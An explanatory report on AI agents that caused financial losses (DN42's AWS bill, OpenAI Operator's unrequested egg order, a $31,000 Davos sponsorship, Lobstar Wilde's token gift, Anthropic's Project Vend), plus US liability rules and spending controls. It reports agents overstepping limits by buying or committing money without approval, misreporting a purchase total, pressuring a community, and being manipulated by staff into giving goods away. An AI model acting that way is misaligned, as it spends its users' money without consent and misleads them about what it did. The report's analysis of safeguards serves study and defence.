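A connection of 20 gigabits per second can carry about 30 million of the smallest possible packets each second. At that rate, trying every address once would take about 4.4 × 10²⁸ seconds, or 1.4 × 10²¹ years, which is roughly a hundred billion times the age of the universe. It would still take about 2.5 × 10²⁰ years with all five servers running at full capacity, and one packet per address would test for only one service on each machine.

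The older system, IPv4, is small enough to search exhaustively. Shadowserver, which scans the internet for security purposes, reports in *Hello IPv6 Scanning World* that it scans 3.7 billion IPv4 addresses in minutes, and estimates that scanning all of IPv6 would take it about 2 × 10²⁵ years. A scanning plan that would only be wasteful in IPv4 can therefore be impossible in IPv6, even with more servers.

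People who scan IPv6 networks first narrow down where the machines are likely to be. The IETF, which sets technical standards for the internet, notes that such shortcuts can keep scanning possible. Narrowing the search is fairly easy on DN42 because its registry records which addresses members have claimed. On the first day, one member pointed out that tools for exploring the registry already existed.

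The agent may have planned a narrower scan. In Lan Tian's post, the heading "What I actually scan" follows the calculation for the whole block, which suggests that the agent named a smaller target when someone challenged it. A smaller target would make the job possible, but it would make the five servers even harder to justify, because a list of addresses short enough to scan in a reasonable time would not have needed them.

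### What DN42's members did

The agent soon annoyed people. It started a second agent that joined DN42's chat channel and kept announcing that data collection would continue. When members tried to opt everyone out at once, it refused, saying each person had to opt out individually. That was a reasonable objection, since it isn't obvious that one member can decide for the rest. According to a summary of Lan Tian's post, it also published a report on which members had been cooperative and which had been hostile.

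Some members responded by feeding the agent false or misleading information. One of Lan Tian's headings is "Wasting AWS Egress Traffic". Egress traffic is data leaving Amazon's cloud, which Amazon charges for. Another heading describes an attempt to use tarpits, which keep an automated reader busy with endless worthless text. The aim was at least partly to make the agent waste its operator's resources.

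The members had good reason to keep this agent off DN42, and they owed it no help. But they could protect the network by refusing to register or connect the agent. Running up the bill didn't make the network any safer, and the person who would pay it might not have known what the agent was doing.

It is unclear how much the pranks added to the bill. InfoQ blames the oversized servers and the duplicated set-up, but doesn't mention the pranks or break down the charges. Lan Tian's account describes the servers first and then the attempts to mislead the agent, which suggests that the members increased or prolonged charges the agent had already started.

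### One participant's record

Nearly everything known about the case comes from a post by Lan Tian, who filed it under "Fun" and was not a neutral observer. Lan Tian says the chat logs "may be edited" for formatting and relevance, but not in a way that changes what people meant. InfoQ's version relies on this account, so it is not independent confirmation.

"Bankrupted" is also Lan Tian's word. It is best read as a joke about a painful bill, since neither Lan Tian's summary nor InfoQ's article describes an actual bankruptcy, and the final bill was less than a third of the first.

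On the first day, a DN42 member thought that the request didn't read like an agent's work and that the talk of deadlines sounded like a scam, but couldn't see what anyone would gain. Hacker News readers of Lan Tian's post later wondered whether the affair was performance art, or whether the supposed operator was itself a language model. These are only suspicions, but a person could have posed as an agent. The record of the exchanges with the community is more reliable than the bill, because many people saw the exchanges, while only the operator and Amazon had direct access to the bill.

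### Did the agent misread its instruction?

The DN42 case is only partly a misread instruction.

The agent's opening message paraphrases the operator's instruction without quoting it. By that account, the agent understood that JertLinc wanted an index of DN42 and set out to make one. Its mistake was that it never matched the size of the equipment to the size of the task. This was a misreading only if an instruction includes the limits that people leave unsaid. Most people who ask for an index of a hobby network do mean "without spending thousands of dollars", and a human assistant would probably have asked before spending that much.

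The operator could easily have said so. The order was vague about what the index should contain and, as far as the agent's message shows, set no budget. It did include a deadline, which may have encouraged the agent to put speed ahead of saving money.

Outsiders were also attacking the agent, in a sense, by deliberately trying to waste its resources. Their messages resembled prompt injection because the agent read text from strangers who wanted it to act against its operator's interests. But nobody needed to trick the agent into renting the servers in the first place.

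The agent started spending because of bad judgment, but the bill could reach $6,531.30 only because the agent had permission to rent almost anything and the account had nothing in place to stop the spending.

### Bills that arrive a day late

Cloud companies charge customers after use, and the charges may not appear straight away. InfoQ reports that Amazon's cost data can lag by up to 24 hours. Amazon's budgeting tool can send a warning or take action when spending passes a set amount, but it uses the same delayed data.

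If JertLinc had set a budget of $100, the agent would have spent it in about 22 minutes at the average rate of $272 an hour. The warning could have come a day later, after the whole $6,531.30 was gone, so a budget of this kind does not cap spending.

Magnus Eriksson, a cloud architect who used to work for Amazon, argued that the company should make billing at least "semi realtime". This is a fair criticism, because a day's delay matters much more when an agent rents the servers. An agent can set up dozens of expensive machines in a loop, while a person working by hand would seldom set up that many by accident and then forget about them overnight.

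Tobias Schmidt, a consultant on Amazon's cloud, recommends that customers set rules to block expensive types of server, so that an agent limited to small ones "caps its own damage". Amazon also logs each request to rent a server within minutes of receiving it, so an alert based on that log can warn the operator long before the cost appears. InfoQ suggests giving each agent a separate account, where strict rules won't interfere with anything else.

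Blocking large servers would have stopped this agent's original plan, but it would not have fully capped spending. The agent also duplicated its set-up, and enough small servers can still produce a large bill. The operator would have needed to limit the number of servers as well as their size. An alert helps only if someone is awake to read it.

Some agents spend too quickly even for that. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) retells a case from a report by Google Cloud and Mandiant. A financial company used an agent to correct discrepancies in its accounts. When the agent came across a corrupted empty value, its tool for formatting the record failed, and the agent kept trying to fix the problem. In under an hour it made more than 15,000 paid requests, at an average of about $3.30 each, and disrupted live transactions. It would have passed a $100 budget in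 about seven seconds.

Churchill concludes that such an agent needs a limit that stops it, and that a dashboard reporting the cost afterwards is not enough. The case is hard to check because the company is unnamed, but the argument applies to any agent that can repeat a paid action without asking. The case is also a simpler example than DN42 of an expensive failure without an attacker, because no outsiders were encouraging the agent.

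### The $14,000 bill from stolen keys

InfoQ discusses the DN42 case alongside a larger bill with a different cause. Amazon charged a three-person company $14,000 for a single day, when the company normally paid $10 to $15 a month.

The company had been experimenting with a chatbot that used language models through Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting them. Attackers took access keys from one of the company's servers and used them to run Anthropic's Claude models at the company's expense. The chatbot was designed to use Haiku, a cheap version of Claude, and the company expected a bill of less than $100. But the keys gave full access to Bedrock, where every model was available by default because Amazon had stopped requiring customers to switch on each one in 2025.

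This was theft, and the chatbot did not initiate the spending. As with Drift's stolen tokens, the attackers could use the keys directly, so they did not need to deceive a model. InfoQ's headline about AI agents with cloud credentials therefore describes the DN42 case better than this one. In both cases, nothing stopped the spending, and the customer learned of it from a credit card charge.

Language models have made stolen cloud keys more valuable. A thief who wants to mine cryptocurrency has to set up servers, avoid detection and wait for the coins to accumulate. A key to Bedrock gives immediate access to models that other people will pay to use, and InfoQ notes that the thief can resell that access without running any equipment.

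The remedies differ too. Teaching an agent to estimate costs would not have helped the three-person company. It needed temporary credentials instead of permanent keys, with access limited to the model its chatbot used. InfoQ slightly overstates the effect of existing controls in saying they would have reduced both incidents to blocked requests. A thief with a working key limited to Haiku could still have run Haiku, although the bill would have grown more slowly.

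### "I should have refund"

After the shutdown, JertLinc argued in the DN42 chat that a refund was due because "the mistake was from AI agent not from Human". DN42's members were also asked to donate towards the bill.

Most commenters on Hacker News replied that this was an expensive way to learn a lesson. A more basic problem with the argument that JertLinc shouldn't pay is that it leaves open who should. DN42's members had sold JertLinc nothing. Amazon had supplied servers ordered with a valid key, and it had no obvious way to know that the order was foolish. The developer of the model might be a better candidate, but JertLinc had chosen to connect the model to a paid account and give it full access. The agent has no money of its own. If its mistakes cancelled the bills it ran up, operators could let their agents order anything and pay only when they liked the result.

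JertLinc's position was partly reasonable. A customer who can't see a charge for up to a day can't do much to limit it, and Amazon controls that delay. Some of the members JertLinc was asking for help had also tried to increase the bill. Both are reasons to share the loss, but neither depends on the claim that the agent made the mistake.

Amazon did forgive $4,637.30. InfoQ says this followed negotiation but gives no reason for it, so it is not evidence that Amazon accepted JertLinc's argument. The law may not offer much more certainty. *Can You Get Your Money Back If an AI Agent Makes a Financial Mistake?* (Bramwell, 2026) describes the legal protections as "murky" even for ordinary purchases delegated to an agent.

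JertLinc concluded that "next time a better agent is needed". A better agent might well have rented one small server, but with the same access to the account, its operator would still have depended entirely on its judgment. DN42 banned the agent and adopted a rule that only real people can take part. The rule may be hard to enforce. Another agent had submitted a correct registration about two months earlier, and JertLinc's agent was easy to recognise mainly because it said it was an agent.

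## Agents that bought, paid or promised more than they were asked

JertLinc had asked for the scan that led to the $6,531 cloud bill, but in other cases an agent spent money when its user had only wanted information, gave a stranger a large sum in tokens, or agreed to a deal that nobody had approved. There are few well-documented cases, and most of the sums are small or uncertain. In the United States, who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing depends largely on whether the customer gave the agent a login and whether the money came from a bank account or a credit card.

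### A dozen eggs for $31.43

In February 2025, the technology columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked OpenAI's Operator agent to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered". He described the result in *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025) in The Washington Post.

To compare prices, the agent needed Fowler's logins for grocery delivery services. Those services had Fowler's credit cards on file, so the logins also let the agent pay. Fowler hadn't thought of this when handing over the logins.

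The agent first found eggs for $5.99 on a site called Mercato, which had a $20 minimum order. Fowler said it could add more eggs to check the final price, but it switched to another service, Instacart. Fowler walked away from the computer and a few minutes later got an alert from a credit card app about a purchase. The agent had bought a dozen eggs for $13.19 and added $7.99 for delivery, $4 in service fees, a $3 tip, a $3 priority fee and 25 cents for a bag. It reported the total as $19.68, but the real total was $31.43.

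The agent bought the eggs partly because it misread an instruction. Fowler had asked it to find the cheapest eggs "I can have delivered", which could sound like the start of an order. But OpenAI had designed the agent to ask for confirmation before any purchase, so it should have stopped however it read the request. OpenAI told Fowler that the agent had made a mistake and that it was examining why the agent "occasionally doesn't send confirmations". The word "occasionally" suggests that OpenAI knew of other cases.

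OpenAI promised stricter confirmation requirements and better detection of ambiguous situations in which "the model should default to asking". That wording implies that the model had to recognise when to ask and that nothing outside it blocked the payment. According to AARP, the American organisation for older people, OpenAI later said that ChatGPT would ask before making a purchase and had been trained to refuse bank transfers. Better training will probably make this mistake less common, but a grocery account without a saved card would have prevented it.

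Fowler bore the cost and mentions no refund, though the eggs did arrive.

### A $31,000 promise at Davos

Another user asked an agent to secure a meeting at Davos, the Swiss resort that hosts the World Economic Forum. The agent found suitable people, wrote to them, followed up and negotiated, then agreed to a $31,000 sponsorship without asking the user. The New York Times reported the story, and CommBox's *An AI Agent Just Spent $31K Without Approval. Here’s What That Means* summarised it.

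CommBox sells customer service software and also uses its summary to argue for tighter control of AI. According to the title, the agent spent the money, but the text describes only an agreement. CommBox doesn't report whether anyone paid or whether the other side let the user out of the deal, so the $31,000 is best read as a commitment rather than a known loss.

If an agent agrees to a sponsorship, the user can get out of it more easily than a card payment, because the user still has the money and the other side has to ask for it. The user may have to pay anyway if the other side could reasonably believe that the agent was entitled to make the deal. *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a paper from the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for American retail banks, says that most US states have a law under which two parties' software can form a contract "even if no individual was aware" of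 it. That provision may not apply to the Davos agent, which CommBox describes as dealing with people.

An agent can write fifty emails unsupervised and still ask before it agrees to spend money. CommBox argues that human approval is a poor remedy because an agent that asks before every action is no longer fast. That is true, but the user at Davos needed to approve only one action. The OpenClaw agent that ordered catering without approval should also have asked first.

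### 52 million tokens for a sick uncle

Lobstar Wilde, an agent that traded cryptocurrency, lost much more on paper. According to ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, OpenAI employee Nik Pash gave it a wallet containing $50,000 in the cryptocurrency SOL on 20 February 2026 and told it to turn the money into $1 million. Pash also created an X account for it. Strangers then launched a memecoin, a token traded mostly as a joke, called LOBSTAR and gave the agent about 5 percent of the supply.

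An X user called "treasure David" told the agent that an uncle had caught tetanus from a lobster and needed 4 SOL for treatment. The agent sent the user all its LOBSTAR tokens, about 52.4 million.

ForkLog and Sikder's *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* (2026) valued the tokens at about $250,000, while Whale Alert's *AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde accidentally sent ~53M LOBSTAR* (2026) valued them at $441,788. Both estimates multiply the number of tokens by a market price, and the price of a new memecoin can change a great deal within hours. The recipient also couldn't count on getting that price, because selling a twentieth of the supply would push it down. Whale Alert reports that the recipient sold part of the tokens for about $40,000, the only sum anyone is known to have received.

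Reports give two explanations for the size of the gift. Sikder reported that the agent sent 1,000 times as many tokens as intended, and Whale Alert mentions observers who suspected a misplaced decimal or an interface error. The intended gift would then have been about 52,000 tokens, worth a few hundred dollars. The Bitcoin Street Journal's *AI agent Lobstar Wilde accidentally gifts $441K in memecoins to user* (2026) instead attributes the gift to a crash that wiped the agent's record of what it already owned, so that after restarting it mistook its entire holding for tokens it had just bought.

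The crash fits better with the agent sending everything it had, because a slip of exactly three decimal places would match its whole balance only by coincidence. But The Bitcoin Street Journal is a minor outlet, and the blockchain, the public ledger of transactions, shows only the transfer and the sale, not what the agent was trying to do.

Pash bore the loss in the sense that the tokens left a wallet Pash had set up. But the tokens were a gift from strangers, and in none of these accounts did the agent send away the original $50,000. No bank could reverse the transfer. The stranger's message was hardly an attack, since it openly asked for money with an absurd story. The agent could send any amount to anyone, and a cap on each transfer would have limited the loss from either mistake.

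### What banks have seen in customers' accounts

Pash had set up a wallet just for the agent, but many people let an agent into the bank account they already use. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, an October article for the news site Axios, that major US banks were finding outside agents inside customers' accounts.

In most of these cases the customer had agreed to the access and given the agent a username and password. The banks still called the access unauthorized, because most of them require customers to log in themselves. Some banks had also tracked agents that contacted call centres or appeared to act independently of their users' instructions.

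That last claim is the most alarming and has the least support. Mills's sources are unnamed, and the article describes no particular customer, transaction or loss. The sources also said that many banks can't tell whether an agent is doing what its user asked. Such a bank might notice an odd transfer but couldn't tell whether the agent had ignored its instructions or followed odd ones. The article is good evidence that agents are operating in people's accounts and that bankers are worried, but much weaker evidence that the agents are acting on their own.

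Mills's sources said Morgan Stanley had begun to block outside agents, but a spokesperson for the bank said it had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms". Both can be true, since a bank may block agents as a precaution. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi were also restricting outside agents.

Mills reports that most banks now allow read-only access or are moving towards it. An agent with this access can see balances and payments but can't move money, much like the budgeting apps that banks already allow. This would suit the many people who only want help understanding their spending, but not anyone who wants an agent to pay bills.

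A Chase spokesperson told Mills that customers should not give their usernames and passwords to anyone. A customer who shares a login may lose the legal right to a refund.

### One wrong $400 purchase

Suppose a customer gives an agent the login to a bank account and asks it to buy a winter coat for no more than $100. The agent spends $400 from the account on the wrong coat.

A customer whose debit card had been stolen would be fairly well protected. Regulation E, the federal rule that implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, limits what customers can lose through unauthorized transfers, as set out in eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*. If a thief had bought the coat and the customer told the bank within two business days of learning of the theft, the customer would lose at most $50 and the bank would cover the other $350. A customer who waits longer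 can lose up to $500, but the extra loss is limited to later transfers that the bank can show a prompt report would have prevented. The Consumer Bankers Association notes that the bank also has to prove that a disputed transfer was authorized.

None of these limits applies if the transfer was authorized. Another part of the eCFR defines unauthorized transfers to exclude any made by a person to whom the customer gave the "access device", unless the customer had already told the bank that this person's transfers were no longer authorized. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, explains in its *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions* that an access device can be a debit card, a PIN or another means of starting a transfer. A bank login that can move money appears to qualify.

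Under the bureau's comment, a customer who lets a relative or co-worker make transfers is "fully liable" if that person spends more than agreed. If the same rule applies to an agent, the customer with the unwanted coat loses the whole $400, even though the agent broke a clear $100 limit. Calling the bank the next morning would protect the customer from the agent's next purchase but would not recover the $400.

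The regulation, as reproduced by Lexaris, defines a person as a human being or an organization, so a software agent is not a person. The customer probably still has to pay for what the agent bought, because a transfer is unauthorized only if "a person other than the consumer" started it. Perhaps the agent is a tool the customer used to make the purchase, in which case nobody else started the transfer. Or perhaps the agent's vendor made the purchase, in which case the customer still pays because they gave the vendor the login.

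Customers who never asked for a purchase have a better argument. The bureau's comment concerns someone who had authority to make transfers and exceeded it, and a person who only asks an agent to find eggs has not given it that authority. But the regulation's own exclusion depends on whether the customer handed over the access device, regardless of the reason.

Lawyers differ on how settled this is. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), an alert from the American law firm Goodwin, states that a transfer is legally presumed to be authorized once a consumer has supplied credentials for an agent to make payments, even if the agent goes beyond what the consumer intended. The Consumer Bankers Association considers it an open question whether giving an agent access to an account triggers the exclusion.

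The rules are even less clear when an outsider hijacks the agent. Regulation E protects a customer when a criminal obtains their access device, such as a login, by fraud. But in a prompt injection, the criminal may never obtain the login, because the agent uses it for the criminal. The association lists compromised agents among the unresolved cases.

### The same coat on a credit card

A customer who had paid by credit card would have a better chance of recovering the $400. Regulation Z, the corresponding rule for credit cards, limits the cardholder's loss from unauthorized use to $50. According to America's Credit Unions' *Credit Card Liability Limits, How Card Issuers Are the Big Loser*, use counts as unauthorized if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder did not benefit from it.

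Apparent authority is the main obstacle. A person has it when the cardholder's behaviour gives others good reason to believe that person may use the card. A shop has little reason to doubt an order placed from the customer's own account with the customer's saved card. Goodwin thinks this standard arguably covers an agent that exceeds its instructions. The Consumer Bankers Association calls the question unclear at best.

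The benefit test matters too, because a customer who wears the coat will struggle to argue that buying it brought no benefit. The association cites a 2001 Connecticut case in which a cardholder received $25 a month for letting someone else use the account. Because of that payment, the cardholder could not claim that the use was unauthorized.

Credit card customers can also dispute a purchase on grounds that don't depend on the agent's authority. Goodwin notes that they can do so if they did not accept the goods or the seller did not deliver them as agreed. The shop in this example delivered as agreed, because it sent exactly the coat that the agent ordered, so the customer would have to refuse the coat or send it back. That is more trouble than reporting a theft, but a debit card customer may not have the option at all. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions*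 (2026) reports that panelists at a banking conference in November 2026 also discussed how credit and debit cards give shoppers different grounds for a dispute.

The big card networks go further than the law and waive even the $50 for unauthorized purchases. The waiver doesn't help the customer with the coat, because it too covers only unauthorized purchases.

Customers could have less protection when agents pay outside the card networks. Some companies are building ways for agents to pay in cryptocurrency, partly to avoid the fees merchants pay on card purchases. The Consumer Bankers Association warns that an agent looking for the lowest price may pay this way even though federal protections might not apply. The association's members earn money from cards, so it has a reason to stress this danger, but Lobstar Wilde's transfer shows how little a user can do once cryptocurrency has been sent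 by mistake.

Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* recommends giving an agent a separate checking account with a limited balance. This is sound advice because the balance acts much like a spending cap. With $100 in the account and no overdrafts allowed, the payment for the $400 coat would have failed, and nobody would have needed to decide whether it was authorized.

### Who should pay, according to those who might have to

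Banks expect to receive most of the complaints, since customers already turn to them when a payment goes wrong. Bank of America, Capital One, ING and others have warned that customers may have to pay if they authorized an AI to shop and it misunderstood them, according to *Your AI can shop for you*, an October 2026 report by the Utah broadcaster KSL.

The banks have a reasonable case against having to refund every purchase that a customer blames on an agent. They can see that an agent spent $400 but not what the customer told it, and some people would keep the goods and claim the money. But the customer can't see how the agent works either, and is much less able to absorb the loss. The Consumer Bankers Association thinks new laws are unlikely soon and may be unnecessary. It suggests private rules that would bind developers and merchants as well as banks, as card networks' rules already bind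 the companies that use those networks.

Merchants who did nothing wrong could lose money when a customer's agent makes a mistake. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) predicts that people whose agents book the wrong hotel or order the wrong bag will try to recover their money through returns and chargebacks. In a chargeback, the card issuer takes the payment back from the shop, which may already have shipped the goods. The law firm sees these disputes as a risk for card issuers as well as merchants. Shops can try to keep agents out, as Amazon is doing in its lawsuit against Perplexity.

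The card networks have so far concentrated on identifying agents. In September 2026, Visa, Mastercard and the payments company Ant International announced joint work in Singapore on identity checks, shared certification and continuous monitoring, according to The Next Web's *Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on ID checks*. Visa and Mastercard had also joined an industry alliance on agent payments. American Banker's *Rain, Visa, Mastercard form agentic AI standards group* noted that the industry was still defining how to authorize agents and catch fraud. Identity checks can keep out impostors and establish which agent made a purchase, but they don't stop a certified agent from buying the wrong item.

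In April 2026 American Express promised to cover some erroneous purchases by AI agents registered with it, Fortune (2026) reported. Under the terms in American Express' *The next generation of commerce*, the customer must have approved a description of the intended purchase, the agent must have sent that description to American Express, and the customer must first try to return the goods where possible. If the agent departed from the description, American Express would then refund the purchase and reasonable related charges.

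A customer who had approved "a winter coat, under $100" would have a strong claim for the $400. One who had asked for a "really nice" coat might get nothing, because American Express may reject claims that depend on subjective wishes and gives that phrase as an example. It is hard to see how the company could do otherwise, but people often shop in those terms, and much of the appeal of using an agent is leaving the judgment to it.

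The egg order would probably fall outside this protection, since Fowler had not approved any purchase. Luke Gebb of American Express told Digital Commerce 360 (2026) that agents can buy only when cardmembers direct them to. That should prevent unrequested purchases made with the payment credentials that American Express issues to agents, but a check on those credentials would not have stopped Fowler's agent, which used an ordinary card saved on a grocery site.

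It is unclear how much of this protection exists yet. American Express said in the spring that it would come "in the future", with full terms to follow. Kiplinger wrote in November that American Express was the only credit card provider offering such protection. It may have started by then, or Kiplinger may have mistaken the announcement for a launch. The promise may cost American Express little for now, because Fortune found that relatively few people were using agents to shop. Still, it is the clearest commitment by any company in this chain to pay for an agent's mistake.

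Agent vendors have mostly offered better safeguards. OpenAI admitted its agent's mistake with the eggs and promised improvements, but Fowler reports no offer to pay. Meta and a coalition on financial standards have proposed an "industry-led framework" for liability, according to FS Vector's *Agentic Payments*. The framework relies on identity checks and on mandates that record what the customer wants. One stated aim is to pre-empt "fragmented or rigid regulatory intervention".

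A New York enforcement attorney took a harder line at the November conference, saying that AI providers should bear the losses when their software exceeds its instructions, PYMNTS reported. There is a good argument for this, since the provider is better placed than the customer, the bank or the shop to make the agent ask first. It would also have more reason to do so if it paid for each failure. But when a request is vague, it may be hard to tell whether the agent exceeded it. A provider that had to refund every disappointing purchase would probably raise its prices or make the agent ask about everything.

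Under current law, customers would struggle to make a vendor pay for an agent's mistake, so the vendor may be the party least likely to pay even when it is the most responsible. Participants in a Consumer Bankers Association symposium thought that customers might have claims over defective products, but doubted that many would pursue small ones. A lawsuit over a $400 coat can easily cost more than the coat, and many vendors' terms require private arbitration and restrict group lawsuits.

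### What Google's payment protocol records

Many of these proposals depend on knowing what the customer asked for. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, is intended to record this. It is a set of shared rules that lets different companies' systems exchange information. According to Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, AP2's records can show the limits the user approved and the information each participant received if there is a dispute.

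Luitel, who teaches artificial intelligence at the University of the Cumberlands, explains the need for such records with an example. A user tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys it anyway. The shop has a record of an order from the user's account, the agent's vendor has a record of the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has a record of the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing in them connects the charge to the instruction.

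The shop's system may have worked normally. The user might have connected the agent to the shop weeks earlier, which gave it an access token that permits checkout. The token is still valid, and the instruction not to buy stays in the agent vendor's system, so the shop accepts the order.

Luitel proposes that the vendor turn each user request into precise limits, have the user approve them, and sign the result digitally so that others can detect changes. A reference number for the task would accompany every request to the shop and the payment service, and the shop would compare the purchase with the limits before accepting it. AP2 meets some of these requirements but does not specify how long companies must keep the evidence or how to retrieve it.

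AP2 also doesn't decide who bears the loss. In the example of the $400 coat, the records could prove that the customer had set a $100 limit and that the agent had ignored it. But under Regulation E, a customer who gives someone an access device is liable even when that person exceeds their authority. If the agent counts as such a person, the customer would be liable despite the records.

The same record could be worth $400 under American Express's terms, because the company has promised to pay when a purchase differs from the approved description. With an ordinary credit card, the record might help show that the agent had no actual authority, but the bank could still argue that the agent had apparent authority. Who pays still depends on a law, a contract or a company's promise.

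A signed record can also hurt the customer. An agent might turn "a coat for about $100, maybe a bit more" into "outerwear, maximum $500", and the customer might approve this without reading it closely. If the agent then bought a $400 coat, the record would show that the customer had agreed to it. Shoppers may well click through approval requests, since OpenClaw's users turned them off because there were too many. Luitel's design keeps the customer's original words, so an investigator could spot the bad translation, but the approval would still count against the customer.

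Checking the spending limit at checkout would be more valuable than the record alone. If the shop's system had compared the $400 order with a $100 limit, it would have refused the order, and there would have been nothing to refund. Shops would have to turn away sales that their payment systems would otherwise accept. They may accept this if chargebacks on agents' purchases become expensive enough.

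In July 2026, Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act, which would generally require agents authorized to act for users to keep real-time records of their actions. It would also direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to identify or develop standards for proving that a user had authorized an agent. Luitel points out that the bill would not expressly require records that connect the vendor, the shop and the payment service. The institute had already started work on agent identity with a draft paper in February, but it proposed starting with agents that work inside a single organization and perhaps addressing consumers' agents later.

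## A small shop run by Claude that lost money

In the spring of 2025, Anthropic let one of its own models run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month, and the shop lost more than $200. This model was a seller, whereas the agents that bought eggs or agreed to sponsorships were spending a customer's money. Later trials gave similar agents better tools, tougher customers and much larger budgets.

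### A fridge, an iPad and a chat channel

Anthropic set up the shop with Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI systems for safety, and described the first phase in a June 2025 report, *Project Vend*. The shop consisted of a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, now an old model. Its instructions were to make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers, with a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The published instructions have a placeholder instead of the starting sum, and the report shows the loss only in a chart of the shop's net value.

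Claudius could search the web, change prices at the checkout and talk on Slack with its customers, who were Anthropic employees. It also kept notes, because the shop's full history would not fit into the model's context window. It had an email tool for ordering goods and asking for help with restocking, but the tool could not send real emails. Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling the agent.

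### Discounts, gifts and an account that did not exist

Employees quickly talked Claudius into handing out discount codes, and other customers used those codes to get their own prices reduced. It also gave away some items, including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube. These small, very heavy blocks of metal had become popular after one employee asked for one as a joke. This hardly counts as a jailbreak, because the published instructions didn't forbid discounts. Claudius did refuse orders for sensitive items and requests for help making harmful substances.

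Claudius also made mistakes without being pressured. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online in the United States. Claudius passed up a profit of about $85 by replying only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold Coke Zero for $3 next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free, and continued after a customer pointed this out. For a while it told buyers to send payments to a made-up account on the payment app Venmo. Anthropic doesn't say whether anyone tried to pay that way.

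On 31 March, Claudius described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. The next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic could not explain what caused this.

### How a sale turned into a loss

The shop's value fell most steeply when Claudius bought a lot of metal cubes and then priced them below what it had paid. Anthropic doesn't give the prices, but invented figures show how such a loss could arise. Suppose a cube costs the shop $80, and Claudius quotes a customer $75 without looking up the cost. The shop would lose $5 on the sale. If the customer then mentions the 25 percent discount for Anthropic employees and Claudius applies it, the price drops to $56.25 and the loss grows to $23.75.

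Even if Claudius had looked up the cost, a 25 percent discount would have produced a loss on any item priced less than a third above cost. One employee questioned the point of an employee discount when "99% of your customers are Anthropic employees". Claudius agreed and announced it would end discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes a much more extreme sale by an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4. The agent had started a "Happy Hour" in which everything cost $1, even a Tesla Cybertruck. When a customer asked to buy credit for later, the agent offered $50 of credit for $1. Another customer then asked for $50,000 of credit for $1,000, and the agent agreed. The report covers seven machines in the offices of AI and related companies but does not give the location of each event.

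The agent then let this customer pay the $1,000 out of the new credit, so the shop received no cash and the customer still had $49,000 to spend. When someone questioned whether the shop could afford the Happy Hour, the agent wrote to Andon Labs for guidance and described the $1,000 as a "major cash injection". It eventually cancelled the orders, so the shop never actually lost the money.

The customer with the $50,000 was clearly taking advantage of the agent. But the first customer had only asked about buying credit, and the agent came up with the ruinous price itself.

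### A better shop with a poor manager

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) describes a second phase, which used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, keep customer records, compare suppliers' prices in a web browser and collect payment before ordering. It still could not pay for anything without a person. Anthropic also told it to check costs and delivery times before making an offer, which raised prices and lengthened waits but made both more realistic. Anthropic counted this instruction among the most effective changes.

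The business mostly stopped having weeks with a loss, and it expanded to New York and London. But Anthropic conceded that the business still could not reliably make a profit on its most popular items.

Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, a second agent called Seymour Cash. Discounts then fell by about 80 percent and giveaways by half. But Cash refused more than a hundred requests for lenient treatment and approved about eight times as many. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. Anthropic suspected that the business had started to make money in spite of Cash. Cash was a weak check on Claudius's generosity because it ran on the same model and had many of the same blind spots, and because its rule against margins below 50 percent was only an instruction.

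A third agent, which designed T-shirts and other merchandise, helped more. Anthropic thought this was partly because that agent had a separate job, leaving Claudius to sell food and drinks.

It's hard to tell how much each change contributed, because Anthropic kept altering the system. Employees had also grown tired of asking for deals, which may explain some of the fall in discounts.

Employees had moved on to other tricks. One proposed a contract fixing the price of 400 pounds of onions at $0.65 a pound, for purchase the following January. If the market price was higher then, the shop would pay the difference, so a rise of ten cents would have cost it $40. Both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 American law bans trading in onion futures. Another employee convinced Claudius, without evidence, that a whole department had voted to name the manager "Big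 Dawg". Claudius ended up announcing that an employee called Mihir was the actual chief executive, and the people running the experiment had to step in.

The agents sometimes made bad decisions without being fooled. After an employee reported that people were taking items without paying, Claudius tried to hire that employee as a security guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

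### The Wall Street Journal's free PlayStation

In late 2025, Anthropic lent a vending machine to The Wall Street Journal's newsroom for three weeks. The columnist Joanna Stern, who stocked it, described the results in an article that also ran in the Greek newspaper To Vima. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine*, the agent started with $1,000 and could spend up to $80 per purchase on its own.

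The first version ran on Sonnet 3.7, like the original shop, and resisted manipulation while only a few people were using it. Then nearly 70 journalists joined the Slack channel. One of them, Katherine Long, persuaded the agent over more than 140 messages that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it then announced a day of free goods. Another, Rob Barry, told it that it was breaking a company rule, which he had invented, and that it had to stop charging, so it set every price to zero. It also approved buying a PlayStation 5, a live fish and several bottles of wine, and gave them all away.

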